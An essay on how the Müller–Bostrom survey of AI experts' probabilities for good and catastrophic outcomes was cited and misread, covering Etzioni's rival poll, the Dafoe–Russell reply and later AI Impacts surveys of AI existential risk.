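Müller and Bostrom's paper refers readers to a companion website for the raw data, and the public version of the questionnaire pointed there for the results. By November 2026 the results page on the PT-AI site had neither, only a heading, a sentence saying the paper describes the polls in detail, and the reference to the paper. The experts' comments were still online in September 2025, on a separate page without numbers. Anyone who wants to recalculate the averages from the individual answers would have to find an old copy of the data or ask Müller and Bostrom for one.

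## How the figures were cited, disputed and followed up

Müller and Bostrom based their argument on the 31% for bad outcomes rather than the 18% for catastrophe. They rounded it to "about one in three" in the abstract, and in the conclusion they cited it as part of their case for studying superintelligence "before it is too late". They didn't mention in either place that the same respondents gave good outcomes 52%. This hardly affects the argument, because a one-in-three chance of harm would justify some research however good the alternative. But anyone who reads only the abstract won't learn that the experts thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

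Müller and Bostrom then put the case "more modestly", saying they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity, so people should investigate the risks. This argument doesn't depend on the survey and would be just as strong or weak if the average had been 5%.

Bostrom apparently charted rescaled medians in *Superintelligence*, and these can differ noticeably from the paper's means. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, for example, rescaling would raise the 5% median for "extremely bad" to about 7%, still below the 9% mean.

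### "Just 8%"

In December 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, described the survey in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He cited only the TOP100 group, writing that its members gave the highest average probability, 40%, to "on balance good" and "just 8%" to existential catastrophe. The paper's abstract would have given readers a very different impression of the survey.

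Muehlhauser wrote the article to explain why he believed AI was an eventual existential threat, so the figure he quoted didn't help his case. Using the TOP100 group was also defensible, because it was the closest to what most people mean by AI experts. However, he didn't mention that only 29 of the 100 had replied, or that they gave another 13% to "on balance bad". He also wrote that AI scientists "are divided" over whether the impact will be positive or negative, but averages can't show whether the respondents disagreed with each other.

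In a 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summarized the survey well in one sentence, giving separate figures for the speculative and the technical fields. But he wrote that Müller and Bostrom had surveyed 550 people, which is roughly the number they invited, not the number who answered.

### "1 in 5 experts"

The most common kind of misreading appears in *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'*, which the security company Sophos published on its Naked Security blog in May 2015. The article opens with the claim that about 18% of experts believe AI will one day pose such a threat.

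The 18% is the average probability that respondents gave to catastrophe, not the share of respondents who expected it. If all 170 had answered 18%, none would have thought catastrophe likely. The average would also be about 18% if 61 of them (36%) had answered 50% and the rest had answered zero or close to it. The published average is therefore consistent with anywhere from 0 to 61 respondents thinking catastrophe at least as likely as not.

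The headline figure may even be too low, because a person who gives catastrophe only a 5% chance could reasonably agree that AI poses an existential threat. The number who agree depends on how much risk counts as a threat. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, while 38% gave them at least 10%. They also mention a 2022 yes-or-no poll of 327 computational linguists, in which 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

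Naked Security also counted some of the pessimists twice. According to the article, just over half of respondents expected a good outcome, just under one in three a bad one and one in five an extremely bad one. Taken as separate groups, these add up to about 101%, even without "neutral". The "one in three" is the 31% for all bad outcomes, which already includes the 18% for extremely bad ones.

The article then argues that even if everyone who didn't reply had chosen one of the good options, one in twenty prominent AI researchers would still expect catastrophe. The arithmetic is correct (18% of 170 is about 31, and 31 out of 549 is 5.6%), but the result is an average probability, not a share of researchers. If everyone who didn't reply had given catastrophe a probability of zero, the average across all 549 people invited would still have been about 5.6%. This is a useful lower limit, and it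 doesn't depend on any guess about what the people who didn't reply thought.

Readers who know the subject well make the same mistake. In the post that separated the groups, Alexander wrote that 5% of the experts in Grace's 2016 survey "predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The 5% was the median probability respondents gave that outcome, so half of them gave it 5% or more.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

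The best-known dispute over the survey began in 2016 with a rival poll by Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous form on Etzioni's behalf that March to 193 of its Fellows, a title for people with a long record of significant contributions to the field. The form quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and its only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows answered.

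| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He complained that Bostrom relied mainly on opinion surveys for data on when human-level intelligence would arrive, and offered his own survey as a correction. To draw a conclusion about danger from the predicted dates, he treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that standard 74 of the 80 Fellows saw no cause for worry.

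One of the 74 was Stuart Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years" but was still alarmed. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine. Etzioni had used his subtitle to present the article as the view of "the people who should really know", but Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he had not asked them about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked their own respondents about this, and more than half of those in the TOP100 group had given the two bad outcomes a combined probability of at least 15%.

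Dafoe and Russell also argued, correctly, that the two surveys agreed about dates. The median TOP100 respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2050, and then gave superintelligence only a 50% chance of following within thirty years. Someone with those views, asked in 2016, would have had to tick "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought his survey's medians put too little probability on late arrival, and had written in his book that its argument did not assume a breakthrough was near. Muehlhauser had made the same point two years earlier. He expected HLMI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to start early because he thought the research would take decades.

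In the rest of the reply, Dafoe and Russell disputed the inference from "far off" to "no threat". By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They answered those who thought superintelligence would never come with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

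Etzioni responded on 2 November in a note below their article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He was glad that all three wanted to judge statements about AI risk by data, said his article had offered "unique data on this topic", and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend drawing conclusions about danger from predicted dates, and said of their remaining differences that "time will tell".

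Dafoe and Russell were right on their main point, that Etzioni's data do not support his headline, since 54 of the 80 Fellows thought superintelligence would come and nobody asked them what it would do. As a poll about dates, though, his survey was in some ways better than Müller and Bostrom's. It drew 80 answers from senior researchers, a response rate of 41%, compared with 29 answers and a 29% response rate in their TOP100 group. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" are also informative, because people who think superintelligence is impossible presumably don't fear it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only seven of 170 respondents clicked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. Superintelligence is a much higher bar than HLMI, which may explain most of that difference, but the difference is also what one would expect if sceptics had been less willing to fill in Müller and Bostrom's longer questionnaire.

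The reply also has weaknesses. "More than half" of TOP100 could mean as few as 15 people. The 15% threshold covers both bad options, so a respondent who put 15% on "on balance bad" and nothing on catastrophe counts towards that majority. But Dafoe and Russell's title is about existential risk, for which the group's average was 8%. Their figure shows that many leading researchers took a bad outcome seriously, which was enough to refute Etzioni, but the number who worried about existential catastrophe in particular is unknown.

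### The same question, asked again

Meanwhile, Dafoe was working with Katja Grace on the first AI Impacts survey, which reused the impact question with small changes. The survey defined HLMI more strictly, changed the worst option from "existential catastrophe" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and added rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of "extremely good".

In the 2016 survey, the median for "extremely bad" was 5%. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the question to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), describes the 524 respondents as optimistic about AI's impact on humanity, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Grace's next survey, in 2022, again had a median of 5%, with a mean of 14%.

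The 2023 survey is by far the largest of these, with 2,704 answers to the impact question. Only its means can fairly be compared with the 2012 and 2013 figures. They were 9% for "extremely bad" and 27% for the two bad outcomes together. The corresponding figures in Müller and Bostrom's survey were 18% and 31% for all groups combined, and 8% and 21% for TOP100, the group of most cited authors. The researchers surveyed in 2023 therefore gave catastrophe about half the probability that the combined groups had given it, and almost the same probability as TOP100.

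The simplest explanation for the lower figure is the difference in samples. Grace's team wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and had no equivalent of the AGI group that supplied two fifths of the answers to the Müller–Bostrom survey. The stricter definition probably doesn't explain the lower figure, because a machine that outdoes every worker at every task is more powerful than one that matches a typical human in most jobs, and should if anything make extreme outcomes more likely. The change of wording at the bottom of the scale could have raised or lowered the figure.

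The mean probability given to "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, which is a reason not to read too much into any single mean. The median did not change, but the share of participants who gave "extremely bad" at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Some researchers may have changed their minds in the year after ChatGPT appeared. But only 559 of 738 participants, about three quarters, answered the impact question in 2022, whereas nearly all did in 2023. If people with little interest in the subject were more likely to abandon the 2022 survey, the 14% was too high.

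### Unsure, or split into camps

Grace and colleagues had thousands of individual answers, so they could examine whether researchers are divided into optimists and pessimists or are each unsure, which Müller and Bostrom's averages don't show. They found that researchers are mostly unsure. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. These results don't settle what the AGI group thought in 2012, but they are a further reason not to paraphrase a 31% average as "a third of experts expect disaster".

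The later surveys also separate some of the fears that the impact question combines. Bill Hibbard worried in 2012 that AI would let a small group dominate everyone else. In 2023, 73% of respondents said authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The most common concern was false information, such as deepfakes, at 86%.

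To find out what people meant by "extremely bad", Grace and colleagues asked each participant one of three further questions, chosen at random. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The third was the same as the first, but with a limit of 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively.

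The answers to these two questions are close to those about "extremely bad" outcomes, which suggests that most respondents had something like extinction or permanent loss of control in mind. But respondents gave a higher median probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI by any cause, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. Different people answered each question, and the gap is smaller than it looks. On the broad question 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% on the narrow one. Because people tend to give round numbers, a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Even so, naming a cause should logically have lowered the answers, and it didn't.

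In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that Grace's team cite, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times lower after seeing example odds for rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. People who write "5%" may therefore mean something much smaller. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and that it would be strange if all of those were mistakes too. Her argument seems right for researchers who work with probabilities every day, though it doesn't show that their 5% is accurate.

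Karger's team also asked experts on several kinds of risk and 88 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. These figures differ from the answers to the impact question partly because Karger's question had a deadline, covered only literal extinction and did not assume that HLMI would exist. The eightfold gap between the two groups is harder to explain, since both answered the same question.

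Müller and Bostrom's impact question didn't tell respondents whether to assume a directed effort to prevent catastrophe, and another follow-up shows that this omission is important. Alexander's post in Astral Codex Ten describes a survey by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett of people who work on AI safety and governance. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, rising to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. Two people with identical views could therefore have answered Müller and Bostrom's question very differently if only one of them assumed such an effort.

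### Who answers, and what they want done

Grace's team could also test whether worried people had inflated the results by taking part more often, which Müller and Bostrom had no good way of doing. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. A few committed activists are therefore unlikely to account for the 5% median.

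Grace's team asked respondents directly about the conclusion that Müller and Bostrom drew from their 31%. In 2016, 49% thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had at the time, and by 2023 the share was 70%. One of Russell's central worries is that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Most respondents called this at least a very important problem, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

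In 2025 a team at University College London reported on a survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not", an argument similar to Etzioni's. But the survey question only asks which worry is greatest, so someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still name disinformation, which is already here. Grace points out that this survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers in 2023. That is a fair criticism, but even with a higher response rate, the question would not have measured how likely researchers think extinction is.

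Grace ran her survey again in 2024 and wrote in the FAQ in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". By May 2026 AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog, so the most recent published answers to the impact question were those of October 2023.

Newer polls cover what should be done. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). When Grace's team asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one. The two results hint at growing unease, but a wish to slow down can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may want to stop because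 the loss would be permanent, while someone who puts it at 20% may want to carry on because they expect a less careful rival to build the machines anyway.
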